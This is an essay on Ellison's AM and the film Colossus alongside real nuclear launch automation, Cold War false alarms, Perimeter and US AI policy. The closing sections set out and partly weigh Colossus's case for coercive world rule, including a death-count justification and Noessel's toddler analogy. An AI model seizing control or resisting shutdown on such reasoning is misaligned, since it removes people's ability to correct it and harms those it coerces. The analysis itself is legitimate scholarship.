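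Harris-Fain (1991), in *Created in the Image of God*, compared the magazine text with four of Ellison's books and found that Ellison had changed the account of AM's grievance by 1979. In the magazine, people let AM think "but to do nothing with it". In the later versions, they created it to think, and there was nothing it could do "with that creativity". The revision turns AM from an idle prisoner into something closer to a frustrated artist. In an interview with Toperzer, Ellison compared AM to an unloved child whose family ignores it.

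Although AM is a prisoner, it can keep people alive for months without food, rebuild their bodies, and create a bird whose head is the size of a mansion and whose wingbeats blow the captives for miles. A machine with these powers could presumably build a spacecraft and leave, but Ellison never addresses this. AM's motive is more convincing psychologically than technically. It was made for a war, and killing everyone else left it without its only purpose.

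Ellison also gave a colder explanation, which doesn't quite agree with Ted's. He told Toperzer that AM was programmed only for war, and that once its parts joined, the same programming turned it on its creators. The Cyberdreams manual gives a similar account, in which killing is AM's "Prime Directive" and AM carries it out perfectly. AM realises only afterwards that it has shut itself inside a dead planet, and it comes to hate the people who made it.

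In Ted's account, AM kills because it hates, so a happier AM might have left people alone, whereas in the manual AM kills because that is its job, whatever its mood. Ted blames AM's makers for creating a mind without considering what its life would be like. According to the manual, their mistake was building an excellent killer without limiting whom it would kill.

Ellison seems to have believed both, though on machines in general he preferred the colder view. Harris-Fain quotes his comment, about a screenplay he adapted from Asimov's robot stories, that mad programmers will produce mad machines: "Garbage in, garbage out." But he didn't think every powerful computer had to become like AM. His novel *The Man with Nine Lives* (1960) has a similar supercomputer that stays benevolent because it obeys Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being.

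### Why these five

Ted says early on that none of the captives knows why AM saved five people, or why it chose them. He later learns why AM wanted someone to torture, but never why it chose him. Ellison had apparently not thought about this much. According to Game Informer's *Classic GI I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream* (2016), when Sears asked him the question at the start of work on the game, Ellison told him that nobody had asked it before, then sat down at his typewriter and began to answer it. SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* calls it the central question of the finished game.

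In the game, each captive has a guilty secret or past trauma that AM can use. Gorrister had his wife committed to a mental institution, and Nimdok assisted Josef Mengele, the Nazi doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz. Players have to help each captive face what happened. Maher thinks this makes the game richer than the story, and it may be richer as drama.

Choosing people for their sins makes AM a different character, a kind of judge, however cruel. In the story, as Harris-Fain points out, there is no certain sign that any of the five helped build AM, so its choice of them looks arbitrary. That is worse for the captives, who can't even tell themselves that they did something to deserve it. Ellison kept to the story's version in 2013, when he told Toperzer that he never explained why AM selected these five.

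### What AM cannot do

The story ends when the captives find a limit to AM's power. They walk to ice caverns in search of canned food but have nothing to open the cans with. Benny, mad with hunger, starts to eat Gorrister's face. Ted realises that death is the only escape. He kills Benny and Gorrister with spears of fallen ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen just before AM can intervene.

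AM had stopped every earlier suicide attempt. It probably fails to stop these killings because it is enjoying the fight. Ted knows AM will let Benny go on attacking Gorrister, so violence among the captives would not have alarmed it as a suicide attempt would. Although AM can keep a mangled body alive for a century, it cannot revive the captives once they are dead. It takes revenge by turning Ted into a soft, mouthless thing that cannot hurt itself but whose mind still works.

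Ellison always defended this as a hopeful ending. He told Toperzer that the killings are "an act of great mercy" and show a spark of humanity that will do the unspeakable out of kindness. The introduction to the story in a 1987 collection of his work, which Harris-Fain quotes, gives his intended reading as "a positive, humanistic, upbeat story". Few people would call it upbeat, but Ted does achieve something, since four of the five are permanently out of AM's reach, and he knew he might suffer for it.

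### AM as a god

Most of the scholarship on AM treats it as a parody of God, and the story contains plenty of support for that reading. AM sends the captives manna that tastes of boiled boar urine and appears to them as a burning bush. After an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, angels carry them back to the sound of "Go Down Moses" and drop them on the floor. The name also fits, since in Exodus God tells Moses that he is called "I am that I am".

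Ower contrasts AM's name with God's "I am", which expresses a being who depends on nothing and is happy alone. AM takes its "I am" from Descartes, and for Ower that makes it a mind that is sure it exists but is cut off from everything else. It can understand and manipulate the world but can never belong to it. People can escape this isolation because they have bodies, which let them love each other, imagine being somewhere else and, in the end, die. AM can do none of these things, so Ower argues that its contempt for "weak soft creatures" is really envy.

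Ower extends this reading to AM's fury over the killings, which he explains as envy of the dead. Ted gives a simpler explanation in the story when he says that AM's toys have been taken from it. Ower is more persuasive about Ted's punishment. AM leaves Ted with a working mind in a body that can do almost nothing, which is roughly what AM thinks people did to it. The story's title therefore describes AM as well as Ted.

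In "The Computer as a Symbol of God" (1976), Charles Brady argued that Ellison was attacking a false idea of God as a puppet-master who pulls all the strings. On that view the story is not really blasphemous, because a believer could reject that idea of God too. Harris-Fain replies that Ellison meant to be blasphemous, since Ellison had said openly that there is no God and that people make gods in their own image. Harris-Fain is surely right about the intention, but Brady could still be right that a religious reader can accept the story.

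When Toperzer asked about God, Ellison called himself an atheist and said he had given AM the character of an uncaring universe, where lottery wins and cancer come at random. This describes AM poorly, because AM has given these five people its close attention for more than a century.

In a 2017 essay, Jeremy Withers connects AM's caverns with the hell of Dante's *Inferno*. Dante's punishments fit the sins of the damned, but AM seems to attack whatever was best in its captives. Gorrister used to march for peace and plan ahead, and AM has made him shrug at everything. Benny was a thinker, and AM has ruined his mind.

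### Whether to believe Ted

Ted narrates all of this, including Gorrister's history. He insists that he is the only captive whose mind AM has left alone, and in the same passage he says the other four hate him and have united against him. A few lines later the fit passes and he starts crying. He is especially unfair to Ellen, whom he accuses of enjoying her captivity.

Henningfeld (2002), in an essay for the Gale guide, argues that Ted's sanity matters most at the end. The killings are a sacrifice if he is sane, but otherwise they may be the act of a paranoid man who already believed his fellow captives were his enemies. Ted himself has doubts, and hopes that Ellen's last expression meant "thank you". Henningfeld also suggests that the five captives might not exist, because readers have nothing to check Ted's account against. This is possible, but the same could be said of any story with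 a mad narrator, and it leaves nothing to discuss.

Ted is a fairly good witness to what AM does, but his explanation of its motive is weaker. Harris-Fain notes that Ted often attributes his own feelings to AM. Ted claims, for example, that all machines have always loathed the people who built them, and Harris-Fain finds it hard to imagine a toaster or a refrigerator bearing such a grudge. The critic George Slusser went further and called Ted the true creator of the hate machine. Harris-Fain doesn't accept that AM's hatred is just Ted's delusion, and AM's behaviour supports him, since it has tortured five people for 109 years.

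Ted's account of AM's motive would be hard to trust even if he were perfectly sane. He doesn't know why AM torments the captives until AM enters his mind, so either he worked out the motive himself or AM put it there, and AM constantly lies to them, especially about food. Ellison told Toperzer that Ted is "psychotic" and that anything he says may be a delusion, but a little later gave much the same account of AM's frustration in his own voice. The account is therefore Ellison's view of AM, but someone who reads only the story can't be sure of that.

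A few of AM's words in the story don't come through Ted. Ellison broke up the text with strips of computer tape, which he called talk-fields. Pohl left them out of the magazine, and according to Harris-Fain they appeared in their correct positions only in the 1987 collection. Cobb observed that readers can't decipher the strips and have to rely on Ted to interpret AM. Decoded, the strips read "I think, therefore I am" in English and in Latin, and don't mention hatred.

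## Should a machine hold the power to launch?

Ellison's war planners hand their weapons to computers without any recorded argument, so the reasons must come from Jones's President and from real strategists who worked on the same problem. Some of these reasons are good. A country that could lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war has trouble convincing anyone that it will hit back, and a machine could help with that. But people get the full benefit only if they give up every means of stopping the machine, and the false alarms of the Cold War suggest they might badly want a way to stop it.

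### The President's case

The President in Sargent's film explains the handover in a television speech, which the film blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta transcribes. He says that everyone makes mistakes and that man can no longer risk them. Colossus, he argues, can absorb more knowledge than any human genius and decides on the facts alone. It "knows no fear, no hate, no envy" and cannot act in a fit of temper. At a gathering afterwards, he recalls Truman's saying that the buck stopped with the president, and adds that responsibility will now pass to Colossus.

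The President's worry about human temper in Colossus is reasonable, and he could have added that a machine doesn't get tired, drink or take bribes. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had spent days in extreme heat and had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer aboard, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and told the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, before others calmed him down. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this story. An American president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, but James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said that during Richard Nixon's last days as president he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House.

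But a machine without fear isn't necessarily cautious. Fear of killing millions by mistake is one reason an officer checks a reading twice, and language models, which feel no fear, have chosen nuclear strikes in simulated crises. The speech also rests on the assumption that dangerous mistakes start with people's emotions, but in the best-known false alarms of the following decades, they started with the warning systems.

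Sci-Fi Film Fiesta objects that accepting responsibility is the point of being a leader. This is a fair complaint about the President himself, though voters might forgive him if his machine really did make war less likely. But they learn about it only after it has taken control. In the novel's version of the speech, which Kirkus Reviews quotes, the machine has been in charge since eight that morning, and in the film it took over at three. The President consults nobody outside a small circle beforehand, but he has to tell everyone afterwards because the machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

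### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The President leaves out the best argument for his machine. Suppose an enemy destroys half of a country's cities and threatens the rest. Retaliation won't bring anybody back, and the enemy will probably respond by destroying the remaining cities. A sane leader might decide not to fire, and an enemy who expected this might risk the attack.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, described a way round the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People can sometimes gain by giving up choices. A buyer who has no authority to go above a certain price is hard to bargain with, and an army that burns the bridge behind it has shown that it can't retreat. This works only if the other side finds out in time. A government that gives its missiles to a machine and seals the machine inside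 a mountain has given up its choice, and describing the machine on television lets the other side know.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, took the idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War*, published the same year. He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors across the United States and set the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn judged this "doomsday machine" on six qualities a planner might want in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. It did very well on several, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed even once, it would kill too many people and do so too automatically.

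Colossus looks like an improvement on Kahn's device because, according to the President, it can select whatever response it considers appropriate, so one stray bomb needn't end the world. But a proportionate response takes judgement, and Colossus later uses its judgement against the people who built it. Kahn's device has no judgement, so it can't spare anyone, but it also could never turn on its makers in that way.

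Schelling's book also contains a reason to doubt that deterrence needs a machine. One of its chapters is about "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a country frightens an opponent with a risk of war that neither of them fully controls. Such a threat can work without being certain. Suppose an attacker would gain G if nobody retaliated and lose L if somebody did, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. The attack is worth making only if

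(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G / (G + L).

If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, an attack makes sense only when the chance of retaliation is below 1 percent. Raising that chance from 90 percent to 100 percent changes nothing, because the attacker would already be deterred at 90 percent. The machine makes a difference only if the attacker thinks a surprise attack could cut the chance of retaliation almost to zero, by destroying the weapons or killing everyone who could order their use.

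### The call for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, thought such an attack was becoming possible. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time. A submarine-launched missile can already arrive in about 15 minutes. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power at five times the speed of sound or more, might take six minutes. Other new missiles manoeuvre in flight or fly close to the ground, so radars may detect them late or not at all.

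Lowther and McGiffin propose a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list, and direct the forces to carry it out. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found eerie similarities to the Soviet dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin say that their system would go well beyond the Soviet one, since it would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. They are right, and this difference makes their proposal more dangerous, because it could act on a warning, whereas the Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions.

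The six-minute figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only roughly 340 miles in that time. It would have to start from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly close to its target. Washington is within that distance of the sea, but the American missile silos, in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and the states next to it, are more than 400 miles from any coast, and submarines on patrol are hard to find. A very fast attack might therefore kill the president but would leave most of the weapons, so the problem is how to make sure somebody can still give the order.

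Governments have solved that problem by relying on people. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command always had an aircraft in the air carrying a general who could take over if its headquarters was destroyed. British prime ministers handwrite letters for submarine commanders to open if they conclude that the government no longer exists. A general or a submarine captain can also misjudge, but each arrangement leaves somebody who can look at the situation and decide not to fire.

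Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station fast missiles near its enemies, so that they would be equally short of time and more willing to negotiate. If the United States struck first, a false report of a coming attack would start a war, and the third option would leave both sides less time to recognise a false alarm. Forces that can survive seem much better, because a country that is sure it can retaliate tomorrow doesn't need to decide in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But launching sooner wouldn't save those people either, because it wouldn't stop the missiles already in flight.

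Lowther and McGiffin are less confident in their proposal than its title suggests. They point out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing repeatedly, and that no program can practise nuclear war this way. A program could play simulated wars instead, but it would then learn its designers' guesses about how enemies behave. Lowther and McGiffin expect artificial intelligence to ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", call it no panacea, and say that whether the country builds such a system is not their main concern. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied on the same website, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand should remain a dead issue.

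### Three decisions in one order

In both the novel and the film, the President makes three decisions at once. He automates detection, so a machine reports whether an attack is under way. He automates launch, so a machine chooses whether to fire and at what. He also makes the handover irrevocable, which is Forbin's main worry. A government can stop after the first step, as the United States did when it built its early-warning radars. It can also stop after the second, letting a machine decide but keeping a way to switch it off.

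The benefits are also separate. Automatic detection saves time. An automatic decision saves more, and means that retaliation no longer depends on a few people staying alive and keeping their nerve. Irrevocability serves only to persuade the enemy that nobody will back down, whether out of mercy, under blackmail, or because a traitor has reached the controls. It doesn't make the machine faster or more accurate.

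*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* accepts nearly everything in the film except the idea that engineers would leave people no way to unplug the machine, and it calls for a panic button. On Schelling's logic, the builders had a reason to leave one out, because a panic button is also a target. The essay asks who gets to pull the plug and when, and any answer tells the enemy whom to bribe, threaten or kill. A working button makes the threat a little less believable, but without one nobody can correct a mistake. Designers can compromise by requiring several people in different places to agree, or by having the machine's authority lapse after a few hours, but they can't have both a threat that nobody can withdraw and a remedy for error.

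Real missiles on test flights carry a device that lets controllers destroy them if they go off course. American missiles on duty do not, even though it could prevent a war after an accidental launch. A common objection is that an enemy who learned the code could destroy the whole force in flight.

Whether a handover reduces the risk of war depends on how many attacks it deters and how many mistaken launches it adds. Let A be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack while people hold launch authority, and A′ the chance once a machine holds it. Let F be the number of serious false alarms in a year, e the share of them on which the machine would fire, and h the share on which people would. The handover helps only if

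A − A′ > F × (e − h).

Nobody knows these numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If there is a false alarm every two years, and the machine fires on an additional 1 percent of them compared with people, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.01, or half a percentage point a year. Over fifty years, that is about a 22 percent chance of a mistaken launch. If the yearly risk of a deliberate attack was below half a percent before the handover, the handover would be a mistake even if it deterred every attacker. But if the machine is less easily fooled than people are, the right-hand side is negative and the President has a strong case. If the handover is irrevocable, people have to get e right beforehand, because they can't act on anything they learn about it later.

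### What the machines reported and what people did

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a test scenario had got into the computer running the live warning system. The Air Force later built a separate centre for tests to keep this from happening again.

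On 3 June 1980 the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own staff could see no sign of an attack, and the displays in different headquarters showed different things, so an equipment fault was the most likely explanation. The false alarm happened again three days later. The cause was a 46-cent chip in a communications device. NORAD constantly sent messages to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. The system didn't check whether messages arrived as NORAD had sent them, and engineers added such a check afterwards.

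Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, describes one of these nights in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone at three in the morning that a couple of hundred Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call put the number at 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when he heard in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. People usually connect the story with the 1979 alarm, though the growing numbers seem to fit the one caused by the faulty chip better.

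The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations with Washington were very bad and less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the control centre for the satellites that watched American missile fields. The computer reported one missile launch, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he didn't know this for certain. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Radar had also not confirmed the launches, though it was too early for radar to detect a missile. The satellites had most likely mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

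*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* thanks Petrov for helping humanity get through the Cold War without a Colossus. He deserves the thanks, but he had no launch authority, and several more people would have had to believe the warning before anyone fired. Nobody can know how close the world came to war that night, because that depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported differently.

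The President could reply that these stories are unfair to his machine. The warning computers of 1979 and 1980 were not designed to judge what they displayed. A better one could have checked the radars and satellites directly, as the officers did, and followed a rule never to fire until two different kinds of sensor agreed. With that rule, it would not have fired in any of these alarms. It's a good reply, but the rule would make the machine much slower. In 1983 it would have meant waiting several minutes for the radars, and a machine that has to respond within six minutes of a launch may not be able to wait. Petrov's best argument was a question about people, not sensors. He asked why anyone would attack in that way, and a machine could answer that only as well as it understood people.

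The causes of the alarms are more worrying than their number. Engineers had not foreseen exercise data on a live screen, twos in place of zeros or sunlight on clouds, just as those at Thule in 1960 had not foreseen that the Moon would set off an alarm. In each case people found the fault after the false alarm and then changed the system. Forbin's team stopped looking when they could find no more faults, and sealed the mountain. After that, only Colossus could have fixed a flaw they had missed.

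### How much Perimeter left to people

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was the closest real equivalent to a machine with launch authority. It went on duty in 1985, although Lowther and McGiffin place it later in the decade. They quote David Hoffman's description of it in *The Dead Hand* (2009) as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders gave the order, but in Hoffman's fuller account people still had a good deal to do.

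In a crisis, the leadership could switch Perimeter on, which gave conditional permission to fire. A small crew of officers in a deep bunker then watched for two further conditions: the loss of all contact with the leadership and the General Staff, and evidence from sensors that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If all three conditions were met, the crew could launch command rockets, and the rest of the process was automatic and very fast. The rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and as they flew across the country they would broadcast launch orders to whatever missiles had survived.

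Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, in which the computer alone would launch the rockets. According to Hoffman, the leadership rejected it. Although the officers were junior, would have been acting under orders, and might have had only minutes to decide, one of them could have refused. Perimeter automated much of the detection and nearly everything after the last human decision, but people still had to activate it and decide whether to launch, and its makers could switch it off.

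Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, thought the system made war less likely. A leader who sees a possible attack on a screen and fears being killed within minutes has a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter, that leader could switch the system on and wait, because it would retaliate even after the leader's death, but only if bombs had exploded. This is the best argument for any dead hand, and it holds only if the system waits for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin's version loses this advantage, because a false warning could set it off.

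The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret. Western readers learned about it only in the 1990s, so it can't have done much to frighten the enemy during the Cold War. It seems to have served mainly to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves. Lowther and McGiffin write that it is believed to be still working, and cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former general of Russia's missile forces, said it had been improved.

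### Locks on the warheads

American engineers worked on almost the opposite problem, how to stop anyone from using a weapon without permission. In 1960 visitors from Congress and the weapons laboratories found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe guarded by a single sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons there. These are locks built into a weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without a code. Later models disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

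The military did not always welcome coded launch locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force left the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that entering them could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Submarines went without such locks throughout the Cold War, and their crews did not need an outside code to get at a launch key until the 1990s. The Navy worried that a submarine might lose contact in a war and be unable to fire. The same worry about decapitation leads others to propose a dead hand.

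Code locks would not have restrained Colossus, because they keep out people who don't have the code, and the handover gives the machine everything it needs to fire. Nor do they prevent a launch based on a false alarm, since a president who believes the warning can still send the right code. The sensors in American missile warheads would have caused Colossus more trouble. They prevent a warhead from arming until they detect the forces of a real flight. Colossus punishes the saboteurs by detonating warheads in their silos, which these sensors are designed to prevent.

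### Pledges and laws in late 2026

No government is known to have given a computer the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The barriers to doing so are mostly policies, which the people who made them can change.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said so jointly with the United States. The one-sentence statement has no definitions, inspections or penalties, and Russia was not a party to it.

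Congress followed a month later with section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected it with the position Biden and China had taken. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which declares it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Although the section is law, it forbids no particular system and sets no penalty. It also supports the use of artificial intelligence in early-warning networks and planning.

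Section 1638 is also narrower than the Pentagon's earlier promise. The 2022 review covered human involvement both in informing the president and in carrying out the president's order, while section 1638 mentions it only in carrying out the order. A plan like Lowther and McGiffin's, with no person between the machine's choice and the launch, would still conflict with section 1638, but a system could report events to the president and recommend a response as long as people carried out the order.

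Congress can write firmer rules about nuclear weapons. In the act for fiscal year 2026, it made deploying at least 400 land-based missiles a requirement of the permanent federal code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* The Federation's overview mentions no rule in that act on artificial intelligence and launch authority. The closest provision that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) survey in *The NDAA* is a requirement to tell Congress within 30 days when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons in general.

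Several members of Congress have tried to go further. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (AGORA's copy), introduced in 2023, would have written the posture review's policy into law through a ban on federal spending. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), released by Senator Slotkin's office in March 2026, would prohibit the Defense Department from using artificial intelligence to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from the same office, argues that this decision should rest "solely with the Commander in Chief". Leaving the decision to the president alone would exclude machines, but it would not address the danger that worried Schlesinger.

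A ban came closest to passing in June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a categorical prohibition into its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It would bar artificial intelligence from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban its use in choosing nuclear targets. The text of a bill from Gillibrand's office (2026) also classes any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence".

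Disputes over other issues then held up the committee's bill. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democrats' opposition in both chambers to the war in Iran. Liang found the House committee's text on artificial intelligence sparser and more deferential to the Pentagon than the Senate committee's. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include firm limits.

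| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decision | Executive policy |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in an enacted law |
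| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command | Not binding |
| Senate committee's bill, fiscal year 2027 | A ban on artificial intelligence in any decision to launch or detonate | Not law by late October 2026 |

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems, with more than a hundred states in favour. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. This suggests that they would rather make their own promises than have other countries write the rules. It doesn't mean that either wants a machine to decide, since the resolution dealt with nuclear command as a whole.

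The difference between a policy and a ban now matters more in Washington. According to Liang, defence secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers can't set limits, the limits have to come from law or Pentagon policy, and Congress has so far passed only a statement of policy on nuclear launch.

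Little is public about what artificial intelligence already does in nuclear command, and Russia and China disclose much less than the United States. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that it would help commanders make decisions but must never make the decisions for them. He described using it to sort large amounts of data quickly and give leaders more time to think. Such uses leave launch authority unchanged, and they could well catch a fault such as the 1980 chip failure sooner than people did. But a president with six minutes to decide can't check how a program arrived at its warning. In 1979 the officers could check with radar and satellite stations, whose reports did not come through the computer that had raised the alarm.

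## Is peace enforced by a machine worth obedience?

The President gives Colossus launch authority to deter an attack, but by the end of Sargent's film, Colossus argues that everyone should obey it because it can prevent war. Unlike AM, which never gives its captives a reason to accept its rule, Colossus gives several, first in its broadcast to the world and then in its last talk with Forbin. Some of these reasons deserve a proper answer.

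### Colossus's argument

Colossus begins with a threat. People can have "the peace of plenty and content" or "the peace of unburied death", and it leaves the choice to them. TCM quotes most of what comes next, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People built Colossus to prevent war, and it has done so.
2. Left to themselves, people would fight again and millions would die, because man is "his own worst enemy".
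3. Colossus can restrain them only if they obey, and it had to kill thousands to make them obey.
4. Under its rule, people will also be rid of famine, overpopulation and disease.
5. They lose nothing real in exchange. Freedom is an illusion, and their pride will suffer less under a machine than under other people.
6. So they should obey.

The story supports the first half of step 1, although the Americans wanted a machine to protect their own side, not police the world. The second half is premature. Cynthia Scott, in a review for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, quotes Colossus announcing that its objective "is now attained". At that point it has been in charge only briefly, and it and Guardian are the only ones in the film to have fired nuclear missiles.

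Colossus asserts step 2 without arguing for it. Nobody is about to start a war when the machines take over, and afterwards the two governments cooperate rather well, first to cut the link and then to replace the triggers in the warheads. They have a common enemy by then, so this is weak evidence of how they would have behaved without one. But it is the only evidence the film offers, and it doesn't support step 2.

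Colossus can make people obey, as step 3 requires. The AI researcher David Pynadath jokes in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007) that, with the world's nuclear arsenal, Colossus could have managed with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." If that is right, its victory is no evidence of good judgement. It is less clear that Colossus needs so much obedience. Scott takes absolute power to be part of its objective, since humans are the ones who start wars. But Colossus already controls both countries' missiles and can shoot down a missile in flight. It could have promised to destroy anything that anyone launched, punished tampering, and left people to run everything else. That would still have required some policing, but not control over personal matters such as Forbin's diet.

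The claim about freedom is the weakest. If Colossus means that nobody has free will, it may be right, but a prisoner and a guard would then be equally unfree, and the prisoner would still want to change places. Colossus has a better point if it means that people have always lived under somebody's orders, and its comparison with human rulers suggests that it does at least partly mean this. Many people in 1970 lived under dictators. But dictators die, and their generals sometimes overthrow them, while Colossus has no natural lifespan and no generals who could overthrow it.

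Colossus also uses the word "peace" oddly. If everyone were dead, there would be no wars, so either of the futures in the broadcast would satisfy a machine whose only purpose was to prevent war. Colossus talks about the lives it will save, but that purpose doesn't require it to care about them. If everyone refused to obey, it would have to back down or kill the people it says it is protecting.

Someone could reject the whole argument and still obey. Forbin often does, and sensibly, because Colossus punishes other people for what plotters do, as it punishes Los Angeles for the tampering in the novel. A family that gives in to a kidnapper doesn't accept that the kidnapper has a right to give orders. Colossus wants more than this sort of obedience. It expects people to end up defending it, and Forbin to love it.

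### Counting the dead

Colossus's best argument is arithmetical. It says it has killed thousands to save millions, and anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters has to take this seriously. Let p be the yearly chance of a nuclear war without Colossus, and D the number of people the war would kill. The average loss is then p × D lives a year. If Colossus prevents every such war, a pure count of lives accepts any yearly number of enforcement killings, K, as long as

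K < p × D.

Nobody knows p or D, so the values in this table are assumptions. Each entry is the largest number of killings a year that the count would justify.

| Yearly chance of war | War kills 100 million | War kills 500 million | War kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 1 percent | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |

The film's death toll, in the thousands, is well below the smallest of these numbers. Destroying Los Angeles would be harder to justify, because nearly three million people lived there in the late 1960s. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills 500 million, destroying the city would use up about seven months of the allowance. If the chance is 0.1 percent and the war would kill 100 million, destroying it would use up about 28 years. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the yearly probability of war,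 which Colossus never states.

Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about the interfaces in science fiction, makes a different calculation in *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*. He estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in all of human history. To a machine that thinks in numbers, he says, sacrificing a million people to save another billion would be "a fantastic rate of return". Spread over 5,000 years, however, those war deaths come to between 30,000 and 200,000 a year, so Colossus would have to keep the peace for between 5 and 33 years to make up for killing a million people. It would still save many more people than it killed if it ruled for centuries, and the historical average is probably too low for an age of hydrogen bombs.

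The larger numbers in the table are a good reason to doubt the method. It would make a million killings a year, or more than 2,700 a day, acceptable for as long as the risk of war lasted.

### What the count leaves out

Noessel bases his defence of coercion partly on numbers and partly on how people respond to warnings. He points out that scientists have given clear warnings about the climate and proposed ways to respond, but many governments and companies have ignored or tried to discredit them. A machine that foresaw a disaster might therefore conclude that evidence wasn't enough to make people act. People already accept some harm for a later benefit, such as an injection, and they sometimes act for others who can't judge for themselves. An adult should grab a toddler who is stumbling towards a motorway, however much the child cries, and Colossus may see humanity in the same way.

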